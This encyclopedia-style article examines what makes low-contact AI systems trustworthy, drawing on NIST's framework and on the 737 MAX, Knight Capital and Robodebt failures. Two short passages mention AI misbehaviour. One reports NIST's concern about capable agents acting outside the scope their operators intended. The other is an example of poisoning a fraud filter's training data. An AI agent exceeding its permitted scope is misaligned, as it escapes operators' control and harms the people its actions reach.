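# Trustworthiness of AI systems that work with little human contact, and degrees of human involvement

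## Systems that work with little human contact

A low-contact AI system exchanges little or no information with people while it operates. Such systems score loan applications, route data through networks, trade securities, apply the brakes in cars and, more recently, carry out long programming tasks without human input. People affected by the results often have no dealings with the system and may not know it exists. Researchers in engineering, law and philosophy study what would make these systems worth relying on and how involved people should be in what they do.

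### The basic terms

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that works towards given objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which influence a real or virtual environment. The definition does not require a user or a screen, so it covers both a chatbot and a model that adjusts the valves of a water plant.

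Definitions differ on where the system ends. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) counts people, software and machines as parts of an autonomous system, which it defines by its ability to act with little or no human supervision. A draft cybersecurity profile that NIST issued in December 2025 is broader. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it extends the term "AI systems" to organisations that incorporate AI. Under that definition, a bank that uses AI is itself an AI system, loan officers included, and it becomes hard to say what human contact with the system would mean. For questions about contact, the system has to be defined as the software and machinery, excluding all people.

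An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for instance a web browser or a command line. NIST asked industry for information on the security of agents in January 2026, and Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, reports its description of them: they can plan and act autonomously, with effects on real-world systems, and organisations can deploy them with little or no human oversight. The "can" matters. An agent that asks a programmer for permission before every command is in near-constant contact with a person. (Recent NIST documents also use the term "super intelligence", or SI. As MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, this is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

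Any such system involves several parties. The provider develops it or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. For example, a software firm may provide a scoring model that a bank deploys. The operator runs the system from day to day and is typically the deployer's staff. An end user is a person who uses it for a particular purpose. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how a deployer will use their system, and a deployer may not see that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

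An affected person is anyone whom the system, or a decision based on its output, affects directly or indirectly. According to NIST, these people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system or application". They also need not be the deployer's customers.

### Contact, involvement and exposure

The question of whether an AI system "has a human involved" conflates three questions: who exchanges information with the system while it operates (contact), who contributes to its decisions (involvement), and who bears the effects of those decisions (exposure). For a given system, these can be quite different people.

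A person can have contact with an AI system without knowing it, as when a caller to a helpline talks to a model and believes that a clerk is answering. A system can also hold data about people it has no contact with. A camera that tracks a pedestrian collects information about her, but she doesn't tell it anything or learn anything from it. A borderline case of involvement is an engineer who set a rule last year, and so shaped every decision that follows from it, but took part in none of them individually. When people argue about whether humans are "still involved", they often disagree about whether such work should count.

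The table applies the three questions to four simple cases, with involvement read as a contribution to the individual decision.

| Case | Contact | Involvement | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression | Other software only | Nobody | Viewers, usually very slightly |
| Credit score with an automatic cut-off | The lender's software; the applicant has none | Nobody, though staff chose the cut-off beforehand | The applicant, heavily |
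| Emergency braking in a car | The driver, for a moment at most | Nobody, unless the driver overrides the system | The driver, passengers, pedestrians and following traffic |
| Coding agent left to run overnight | The programmer, in the evening and again in the morning | The programmer for the task and perhaps the final review; nobody for the steps between | The employer, users of the software, owners of any system the agent reaches |

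Video compression is mostly an easy case. The viewer receives a picture through the compression model roughly as a caller hears a friend through a telephone line. The risk depends on what the picture is for. Nobody loses anything if a model smooths away some grain in a film, but someone may lose a court case if it smooths away a number plate in security footage. The software and the degree of contact are the same in both cases, so neither determines how much is at stake.

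If the lender in the credit case replaced its automatic cut-off with a loan officer who read each score and decided, a person would be involved in the decision. The applicant would still bear the outcome and still have no way to point out that one of the records behind her score was out of date. A lender that advertises human involvement therefore tells her little about her own contact with the process.

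Emergency braking shows that being physically present is different from being involved. The driver is in the car and exposed to the danger, but the system is meant for moments when she is looking elsewhere and contributes nothing. The familiar labels (human in, on or out of the loop) are attempts to answer questions such as whether a person who could have stepped in counts as involved.

Human contact with the coding agent varies over time. The programmer may write a page of instructions at six in the evening and read a long summary at eight the next morning. An average would hide the fourteen hours in which the agent chose files, installed packages and ran programs alone. Exposure is also more open-ended than for a credit score, because nobody can list in advance every system the agent will touch. NIST has begun to plan for this problem. According to MeriTalk, its road map for AI incidents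 includes voluntary principles for cases in which highly capable agents act outside the scope their operator intended during training and evaluation. Participants in the workshop behind the road map warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

This distinction also reveals a problem in NIST's guidance on which risks to address first. NIST says priorities may differ between systems that interact directly with people and systems that do not. It suggests a higher initial priority where the training data are sensitive or the outputs affect people directly or indirectly, and a lower one for systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A model that balances an electricity grid, trained on sensor readings and connected only to other machines, fits the description for lower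 priority, but it also fits the one for higher priority because a blackout harms many people. NIST acknowledges that "non-human-facing AI systems can have downstream safety or social implications", but it does not say which priority applies when a system fits both descriptions. It seems better to start by asking how exposed people are to a system's effects, since little contact is at most weak evidence of little exposure, and for infrastructure it is hardly evidence at all.

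### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. Either can exist without the other. For example, a driver may rely on a lane-keeping system in fog too thick for its cameras, and a hospital may refuse to use a diagnostic model with an excellent record.

Chance and colleagues similarly separate the user's trust in a system from the system's objective trustworthiness, and both from the context in which the two meet. They treat trustworthiness as the result of assessing the system against appropriate standards. Their definition of a single trustworthiness quality is harder to accept. They define it as a property that promotes reliance on a system or enables its adoption, with respect to the views of its stakeholders. A soothing voice or a well-known brand also promotes reliance. Unless the stakeholders'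 views are already well informed, such a definition measures how persuasive a system is, and the distinction between trust and trustworthiness begins to blur.

Part of a person's trust in a system exists before they know the system. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of the assurances that designers can build into autonomous systems, includes in its model of trust a person's consistent tendency, across many situations, to be willing to depend on artificial agents. The survey also points out that an operator's perspective on trust changes with the level of interaction. NIST warns that people may assume that AI systems work well in all settings, and that they often perceive them as more objective than humans, correctly or not.

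*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2020 review of the empirical literature by Glikson and Woolley, which found that trust in virtual and embedded AI starts high and falls as people interact with it. The suggested explanation is that users' initial expectations may not have matched the system's actual performance. If so, using a system brings trust closer to what the system merits. One could infer that people who never use it keep their initial opinion, but the review covered people who used the systems, and others may form their opinions in other ways, such as from news reports.

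This evidence has a wider gap. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) observes that experiments on trust often take place in simplified laboratory settings, where the participant supervises the AI and analyses its outputs, and neither deals with anyone else. The paper argues that this setup represents real-world relations between people and AI poorly. It proposes studying AI as part of a socio-technical system, which depends on human behaviour and social institutions as well as hardware to function properly. The objection is especially strong for low-contact systems. A loan applicant, for example, neither chooses nor supervises the scoring model, and it would be odd to say that she relies on it in the way the lender does.

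A claim that a system is trustworthy needs to specify who can rely on it and for what. A lender can reasonably rely on credit scores that predict defaults accurately across thousands of loans, even if one applicant's score is badly wrong because her file includes somebody else's debt. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness, and predictive accuracy falls under only one of them.

### Autonomy and capability

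A system's autonomy is how much it decides and acts without human involvement, while its capability is what it can do and how well. Commentators tend to treat a more capable system as if it were therefore more autonomous.

Chance and colleagues illustrate the spread of AI with examples that include robot vacuum cleaners and models that predict the shapes of protein molecules. These two examples show how widely a system's autonomy and capability can differ. A robot vacuum cleaner runs for an hour without human help but does only one simple task. A protein model does something an unaided biologist could not, but its prediction has no effect until a person decides what to do with it.

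Capability is mostly a property of the AI system itself, while autonomy depends on how the deployer sets it up. The same coding model can suggest single lines for a programmer to accept or reject, or work overnight with permission to change files. Deployers usually grant wider permissions because a system is more capable, but an incautious deployer can give a great deal of autonomy to a system that does its task badly.

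Autonomy also differs from low contact. A chatbot that composes every reply without anyone's approval is highly autonomous in its writing, but it is in constant contact with a person. A fraud model may instead pass each suspicious payment to an analyst, who decides whether to block it. That model has little autonomy, even though the account holder has no contact with it.

### The spectrum in NIST's framework

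Appendix C of the framework, two pages on interaction between people and AI, sets out the possible divisions of labour. Configurations of humans and AI, NIST writes, "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". Along this range it names three roles for the system:

- It makes decisions autonomously.
- It defers the decision to a human expert.
- A human decision-maker uses it as an additional opinion.

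At a lender, a model might approve and reject applications by itself, send difficult ones to an underwriter, or supply a score that an underwriter consults while making her own decision. This spectrum describes how involved the lender's staff are in the decision and does not cover the applicant's place in the process.

Each role covers a wide range of arrangements. A model that defers needs a rule for when to do so, and the underwriter's job is very different if that rule sends them one file in three rather than one in a thousand. If the rule depends on the model's own confidence, the underwriter will never see the cases in which the model was confident and wrong. The term "additional opinion" similarly covers both an underwriter who forms a view before looking at the score and one who copies the score into the decision box. NIST calls for further study of how far people have the power and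 incentive to challenge an AI system's output, and suggests collecting data on how often, and why, they overrule deployed systems.

NIST also notes in the appendix that some AI systems may not require human oversight, such as models that improve video compression, while others may specifically require it. NIST offers no test for telling them apart. The compression example is probably exempt because its exposure is low, and the exemption looks doubtful when the video is evidence in a trial, where exposure is higher. Oversight means monitoring and review that detect failures and lead to their correction, which is different from involvement in each decision. A lender can let its model decide every application alone and still audit the results each month, but exempting the model from oversight would mean giving up the audits too.

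Appendix C lists all of this under issues that merit further consideration and research, so the spectrum is not a finished classification. The other issues on the list give reasons for caution about human involvement. People bring cognitive biases to every stage of a system's design and use, and the system's opacity may make these worse. People also differ in how they interpret its outputs and explanations. In some conditions, for example in judgements based on perception, the AI part can amplify human bias, making the joint decision more biased than either the person's or the system's alone. A well-organised team of people and AI can also outperform either alone. Appendix C cites no experiments for these claims, but they are enough to rule out the assumption that moving a system towards the manual end of the spectrum must improve its decisions.

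NIST is now revising its AI Risk Management Framework, which it released on 26 January 2023. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and other trade associations wrote to the Commerce Department, asking it to preserve the framework's core structure while it prepared "targeted modifications" (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a companion profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would presumably cover grid controllers and similar systems that work with little human contact.

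According to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the new version was still in progress in late August 2026. The passage on human roles contains none of the topics marked for removal, although the appendix's support for demographically diverse teams may well be removed.

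## Why limited contact changes what trustworthiness requires

People who use a product supply its maker with a steady flow of information about how well it works. Low-contact systems get little of it, and this is the main reason for judging their trustworthiness differently. The argument has four premises:

1. People learn how far to rely on a system by using it.
2. Users notice a system's errors and report them.
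3. People affected by a decision can contest it if they can see it.
4. A system with little human contact loses all three benefits.

If the premises hold, anyone who wants to know whether to rely on such a system needs evidence from other sources, such as tests, operating records and audits.

Three well-documented failures challenge the premises: a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, a trading loss at the broker Knight Capital, and Australia's Robodebt scheme. In all three, the software followed rules that people had written and did not use machine learning, which is a large part of why investigators could later explain what went wrong.

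### Learning how far to rely on a system

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls a user's trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is in a given scenario. Too much trust can lead to harm, and too little leads people to avoid a useful system or to micromanage it. People calibrate their trust through use, as the system meets or falls short of their expectations, and the adjustment can be uneven. Liebherr and colleagues report that in some studies users reacted more strongly to a fall in reliability than to a comparable rise, and that false alarms damaged trust more than missed detections did.

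A dispatcher who compares a traffic model's predicted arrival times with the real ones will probably notice within a month that the model predicts arrivals too early when it rains. If the same predictions go straight into a warehouse's scheduling software, the warehouse may just run late on wet days without anyone tracing the delays to the model.

Liebherr and colleagues call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. This definition needs amending for cases where a system affects people who don't use it. A loan applicant needs the lender to get her records right, but the lender is the user of the credit score, so her requirement may never enter the specification. Designers of a high-contact product tend to learn about requirements they forgot through complaints, but designers of a low-contact system have to ask about them beforehand.

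One can object that contact also teaches people the wrong things. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients dealt with her in person and most likely went on trusting her. AI systems can mislead their users in similar ways. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, write that people follow machines blindly and also override them at their own discretion, often without knowing which they are doing. Psychologists have studied blind following, known as automation bias, in many experiments. Unlike a valve controller, a chatbot can also flatter people into relying on it.

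This objection would defeat the claim that contact makes a system more trustworthy, but the argument from lost feedback depends only on the claim that use provides some evidence that is otherwise missing. Alemi's patients could judge her manner and perhaps the effects of her prescriptions, but they couldn't judge her degree, which somebody had to investigate. Nearly all the evidence about a low-contact system has to be gathered through deliberate checks like that one.

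The 737 MAX complicates the first premise in another way, because its pilots were in constant contact with the aircraft but had no contact with one of its functions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It activated only in unusual conditions, so a pilot could fly the aircraft for months without encountering it, and Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain it. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

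A different Lion Air crew had encountered the fault on the same aircraft the evening before the first crash. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported warnings about airspeed and altitude, but not that they had needed to switch off the motor. Reporting an error well requires some idea of what caused it, and these pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS existed.

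Disclosure alone did not prevent the second crash, which happened four months after pilots learned about MCAS in November 2018. The function still relied on one sensor, and the crew had very little time to diagnose the fault among several alarms. The case suggests that human contact should be assessed for each function rather than for the machine as a whole. An AI model inside a car, a phone or a hospital's record system can have no human contact, even though people use the product all day.

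### Noticing errors in time

Knight Capital's trading made up roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm, sets out how Knight lost more than $460 million through an error that lasted about 45 minutes. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

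The error began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. SMARS included a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that Knight had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had nothing to make it stop. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code but missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg.

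On 1 August, orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and started the old function. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had signals that something was wrong. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up on their risk monitor. The monitor gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the position was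 building up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

Human intervention then made things worse. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Customers could hardly have raised the alarm, because Knight had filled their orders and everything presumably looked normal to them. Other traders saw prices jump. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones, but they could not tell that a missed server was the cause. The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Users notice errors that affect what they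 receive, but a system can fail badly while giving them exactly what they asked for.

Speed would have been a problem even with attentive users. At its average rate, SMARS completed nearly 180,000 trades in the two minutes it might take to write a complaint. A report can still help people repair the system afterwards, but only an automatic limit can contain such an error while it is happening. The SEC identified a suitable check, which was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

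Knight had also received a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. An organization can evidently receive feedback without using it, as the Australian case shows on a much larger scale.

### Contesting a decision

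Robodebt was a government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each one. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would assume she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income, and could then treat her benefits as a debt.

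The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that it produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator. *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate committee that called for the Royal Commission, puts the illegitimate debts at about A$1.73 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private collection agencies, for almost A$752 million. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that set up the inquiry, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. The two figures may count different groups.)

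*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that one phase of the Robodebt scheme involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". AIhub argues that removing people from the process in effect denied those affected any recourse, or any understanding of why the decision had gone against them.

Recipients saw the scheme's output in the notices it sent them, but they mostly couldn't see its method. The student in the example might know that she owed nothing, but to show where the error lay, she would have to know that the scheme had divided her income by 26. The third premise, that people can contest a decision they can see, is therefore true only if they can also see how the deployer reached it.

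Many people objected anyway. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The government later reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The successor government's statement lists victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers among those who had raised concerns. A new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but the dates alone show that the scheme continued for almost three years after it came under heavy criticism.

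This case complicates the argument from lost feedback, in which the problem is missing information. The deployer received the information but did not change its behavior, and it could have ignored an audit report just as easily. Any substitute for feedback must therefore go to someone with both the duty and the power to act on it.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address both problems. The Commission recommended that where government services use automated decisions, affected people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit such systems for technical quality, fairness and usability. Finally, it recommended better ways for frontline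 staff to give feedback and for managers to respond. A clerk who hears the same complaint 20 times in a week can tell that something is wrong with more than one file. A government loses this kind of knowledge when citizens deal with software, and better staff feedback would preserve some of it.

### What can justify reliance without feedback

Philosophers have asked more generally what justifies relying on a machine. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the expectation of goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Someone whose car won't start is disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it, as she may well feel if a friend reveals a secret. Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever possible to trust an AI system in this fuller sense.

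The dispute matters less for low-contact systems than for companions or assistants, because hardly anyone forms a relationship with a system such as an order router. The extra factor seems to belong to the people behind the system. This matches what Durán and Pozzi call the reductive account, on which trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. Robodebt fits that account fairly well if it also includes the deployer. *Accountability and justice* reports that the scheme made many people less willing to engage with and trust government services. They had reason to feel betrayed by the government rather than by a formula.

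Another account in Durán and Pozzi's survey equates trust in AI with relying on it without monitoring it, and so without updating one's beliefs about it. On this account, a deployer who leaves a system unattended thereby trusts it, and the remaining question is what could justify doing so. The survey discusses two answers:

- Transparency justifies reliance by revealing how an algorithm works inside: the causal connections and dependencies that lead to its output.
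- Computational reliabilism accepts that the inside may remain opaque. It justifies belief in the outputs through indicators of reliability, among them the system's technical robustness, its fit with established computer-based scientific practice, and the way scientific communities come to accept results.

Reliabilism is hard to apply to low-contact systems because a track record requires someone to compare outputs with the truth, and this information tends to be missing. A record of 10 million decisions is little evidence of reliability if nobody found out which were right. Reliabilism still seems like the natural choice for these systems because it doesn't require people to understand how they work. People rely on thermometers without knowing much about mercury, and an engineer can establish that a model performs well without being able to say how. But reliability across many cases doesn't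 help an applicant whose own file is wrong, who needs at least enough transparency to find the mistake.

Transparent code gives no protection until someone inspects it. Knight Capital's engineers had access to every line of Power Peg for nine years, and a simple retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault. Transparency and indicators of reliability work better together, with indicators for most decisions and enough transparency to investigate a particular one.

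A sceptic might call these requirements excessive, since people already trust a lot of background software on the strength of tests alone. That objection seems right for narrow software with a complete specification, such as the video compression used for films. As Chance and colleagues note, testing and related methods have given assurance of software for several decades, and a calculator needs fewer trustworthiness qualities than a medical decision system does.

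But tests have limits elsewhere. A test checks a program against its specification, and Robodebt could have passed because its software correctly applied a faulty rule, that income could be averaged. Tests of the new code at Knight would not have revealed that one server lacked it. People probably don't trust ordinary background software on tests alone, either. Widely used software has usually been through years of bug reports, many from programmers whose own work broke when the software failed.

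Learned models are also harder to check. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt's automation as a "system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions. Investigators could therefore point to the faulty rule. A model trained on data may contain no such rule, and its mistakes can be scattered across cases with nothing obvious in common. Often there is also no full specification to test it against. Chance and colleagues point out that most existing standards assume fixed requirements that engineers can state completely before operation, which suits neither machine learning nor systems that adapt in use. Some researchers they cite think adequate proof before deployment is impossible for complex, highly automated systems, so some checking has to continue while the system runs.

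The lessons from the three cases are mostly about the organisation around the software. Boeing let a single sensor drive a powerful function, Knight had no automatic stop, and the Australian government persisted despite complaints. A learned model in the same place would have been exposed to the same failures, and the cause would probably have been harder to find. According to the report of NIST's recent workshop on AI incidents, as quoted by MeriTalk, response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. Participants stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities among vendors.

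### NIST's seven characteristics when nobody is at the interface

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST says that these characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that improving one often means compromising on another. Several of the definitions depend on someone interacting with the system, so they need some adaptation where nobody does.

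The other characteristics of trustworthiness depend on validity and reliability. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Without users, it can be hard to find out what the right answer was. A lender sees which of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It would have to look for wrongful rejections, for instance by lending to a small random sample of people whom the model would reject. NIST adds that risk management may need human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. The deployer of an unattended system therefore has to decide beforehand what should trigger that intervention.

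NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. It expects safety to improve when, among other things, end users make responsible decisions and a system that deviates from its operators' intentions can be shut down or modified. A system with no end user needs a safe state that it can reach unaided. An order router can stop sending orders, but a grid controller has no obvious safe state, because switching off may cause the blackout it is meant to prevent. Designers of such systems have to build a fallback and test it as carefully as the main function.

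Limited human contact makes attacks harder to notice and resilience harder to achieve. If an attacker tampers with a chatbot and it starts giving bizarre answers, thousands of people will see them. But if someone poisons a fraud filter's training data so that one gang's payments go through, the gang may be the only people who notice. The deployer therefore can't wait for a complaint and has to test the filter regularly with cases whose answers it knows. NIST's description of resilience includes the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully". Systems often do this by handing over to a person, which works only if someone is ready to take over.

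By NIST's definition, an AI system is transparent to the degree that people who interact with it, knowingly or not, can get information about the system and what it produces. This covers a caller who mistakes a chatbot for a clerk, but it doesn't obviously cover a loan applicant whose data the lender's software sends to a scoring model, because she doesn't interact with the model. Yet NIST also says that transparency is often necessary for redress when outputs are wrong, and the applicant is the one who would seek redress. For low-contact systems, transparency should therefore extend to the people they affect. The deployer has to tell these people that the system exists, because they won't look for documentation of a system they don't know about.

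Accountability then requires an identifiable body that will answer for the result. NIST says accountability also presupposes transparency. Slosser and colleagues argue that people accept administrative decisions, whether made by officials or automated, largely because they can trust the outcomes to be correct and open to remedy. They doubt that putting a human in the process ensures either quality.

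When an AI system has no user to receive an explanation, the deployer owes different kinds of explanation to different people. NIST distinguishes three kinds of information: what happened in a system (transparency), how it reached a decision (explainability), and why, including what the output means to the user (interpretability). An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works. An investigator needs a record from which to reconstruct what happened, possibly years later. The affected person needs to know why, in terms that let her dispute the result. She can check a reason such as "your income exceeded the limit in March", but she can't check a list of model weights.

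An example from Durán and Pozzi shows that an explanation can easily go to the wrong person. NarxCare, a system widely used in the United States, gives physicians a score for a patient's risk of misusing or becoming addicted to pain medication. A high score may lead a physician to doubt what the patient says about her pain. An explanation on the physician's screen would help the physician interpret the score, but the patient is the one who knows whether the underlying records are correct, and she can correct them only if somebody shows them to her.

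NIST links privacy to freedom from intrusion and to people's ability to consent to the disclosure of facts about themselves. An app can ask for consent on its first screen, even if few people read the request, but the operator of a camera that counts pedestrians can't ask them this way. AI systems can also infer private facts that nobody disclosed. The duty to inform affected people can itself conflict with their privacy. To notify every pedestrian, the camera's operator would have to identify them, which is much more intrusive than counting them. A public sign and a strict limit on what the system stores seem better than individual notice in that case. A lender already holds the applicant's address, so this conflict doesn't excuse it from notifying the applicant individually.

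Fairness probably depends least on contact. One rejected applicant can't tell whether a model treats people like her worse than others, and more contact with the model would hardly help. To detect such a pattern, the deployer or an auditor has to compare outcomes across groups, as they would for a high-contact system. NIST notes that a system with balanced predictions can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or without good internet access. In a low-contact system, this problem arises mainly when people ask for a review. If they can only do so through an online form, the deployer will hear less from people who have trouble using one.

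### Contact and consequence

Someone could accept everything above and still argue that scrutiny should depend on how much harm a system can do, rather than on how much contact it has with people. A trivial system that nobody ever sees would then need far less scrutiny than a dangerous one that a thousand people use every day. NIST also sets priorities by severity. It calls for the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death, and asks developers and deployers to consider adjusting their transparency practices when life or liberty is at stake.

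The objection is correct about how much evidence a system needs, but contact affects where that evidence can come from. A hospital that introduces a diagnostic model for its doctors and a ministry that automates debt notices may both need very strong evidence. The hospital can get part of it from doctors who say when they disagree with the model (although some will defer to it too readily), while the ministry has to build a way to find errors.

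| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Much contact** | Film recommendations. Ordinary tests and users' complaints are enough. | Diagnostic advice to a doctor. Users' reports help, but the hospital also needs tests for errors that doctors miss or accept too readily. |
| **Little contact** | Video compression for entertainment. Tests before release and occasional samples are enough. | Benefit debts, order routing, flight control. Tests, automatic limits and independent audits have to replace users' reports, and affected people need notice and a path to review. |

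A system's place in the table can change even if its code doesn't, as when a court receives compressed video as evidence. Its place also depends on scale. Each of the 212 orders at Knight was a small retail order, so assessing them one at a time would have put SMARS among the systems with minor consequences. SMARS was dangerous because it could repeat an error so many times before anyone stopped it. An estimate of consequences therefore has to cover the whole period in which a fault could run undetected, which is usually longer when there are no users to notice it.

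## Scales of automation

Engineers have graded automation in levels since the 1970s. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform, and lists levels from high to low. A level is meant to show how much of a job the machine has taken over, but the scales grade different things, so level 4 on one may have little in common with level 4 on another.

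### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. The scale describes ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer.

| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
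| 1 | Carries out a task that the person has fully worked out | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | Need not follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it before carrying it out | Has plenty of time to stop it |
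| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report it | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | May never learn of it |

The first level makes sense for a robot on the seabed. An operator on a ship can't turn an underwater valve by hand, so a machine has to do the physical work even at the lowest level. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, also has a machine do the physical work at the first level in its revised version of the list. The version that researchers now cite most often, from 2000, begins with a computer that offers no help. Two authors who refer to "level 1" may therefore mean different arrangements.

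The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 grade how far the computer narrows down the options, and levels 5 and 6 concern whether it can go ahead without approval. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in what it tells the person. The scale therefore grades involvement at the lower levels and mostly contact at the upper ones. An order router that reports every trade to its operator (level 7) and one that reports trades only on request (level 8) could make exactly the same trades. The scale doesn't measure exposure, since it covers only the operator and no other people.

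The steps also differ in size. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving from approval at level 5 to veto at level 6 changes the kind of role the person has, but the scale counts it as just another step.

### Four functions instead of one

A weather service may collect and process all its data automatically and still leave the decision to issue a storm warning to a forecaster. A single level can't describe this arrangement well. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a system's work into four functions and grade each separately:

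- **Acquiring information:** sensing and recording data, and sometimes sorting or highlighting them.
- **Analysing information:** drawing inferences from the data, such as a prediction or a risk score.
- **Selecting a decision:** choosing among possible actions.
- **Carrying it out:** performing the chosen action.

Designers use the model to propose a level of automation for each function and then consider how it would affect the people who work with the system. The main criteria are these people's mental workload, situation awareness (whether they know what is going on), complacency and loss of skills. Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability, the consequences of its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems. If a proposed level would leave operators unable to follow events, the designer can lower it for that function without changing the others.

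This procedure reflects a premise that the ten levels leave out. Parasuraman and his co-authors write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, when a computer starts drawing the weather maps that a forecaster used to draw by hand, she has to judge whether the computer's maps are right, possibly without the practice that drawing them gave her.

The ten levels fit the third function best, since they are mostly about options and approvals. They have to be interpreted more loosely for the first two, because people don't normally approve or veto data such as a temperature reading.

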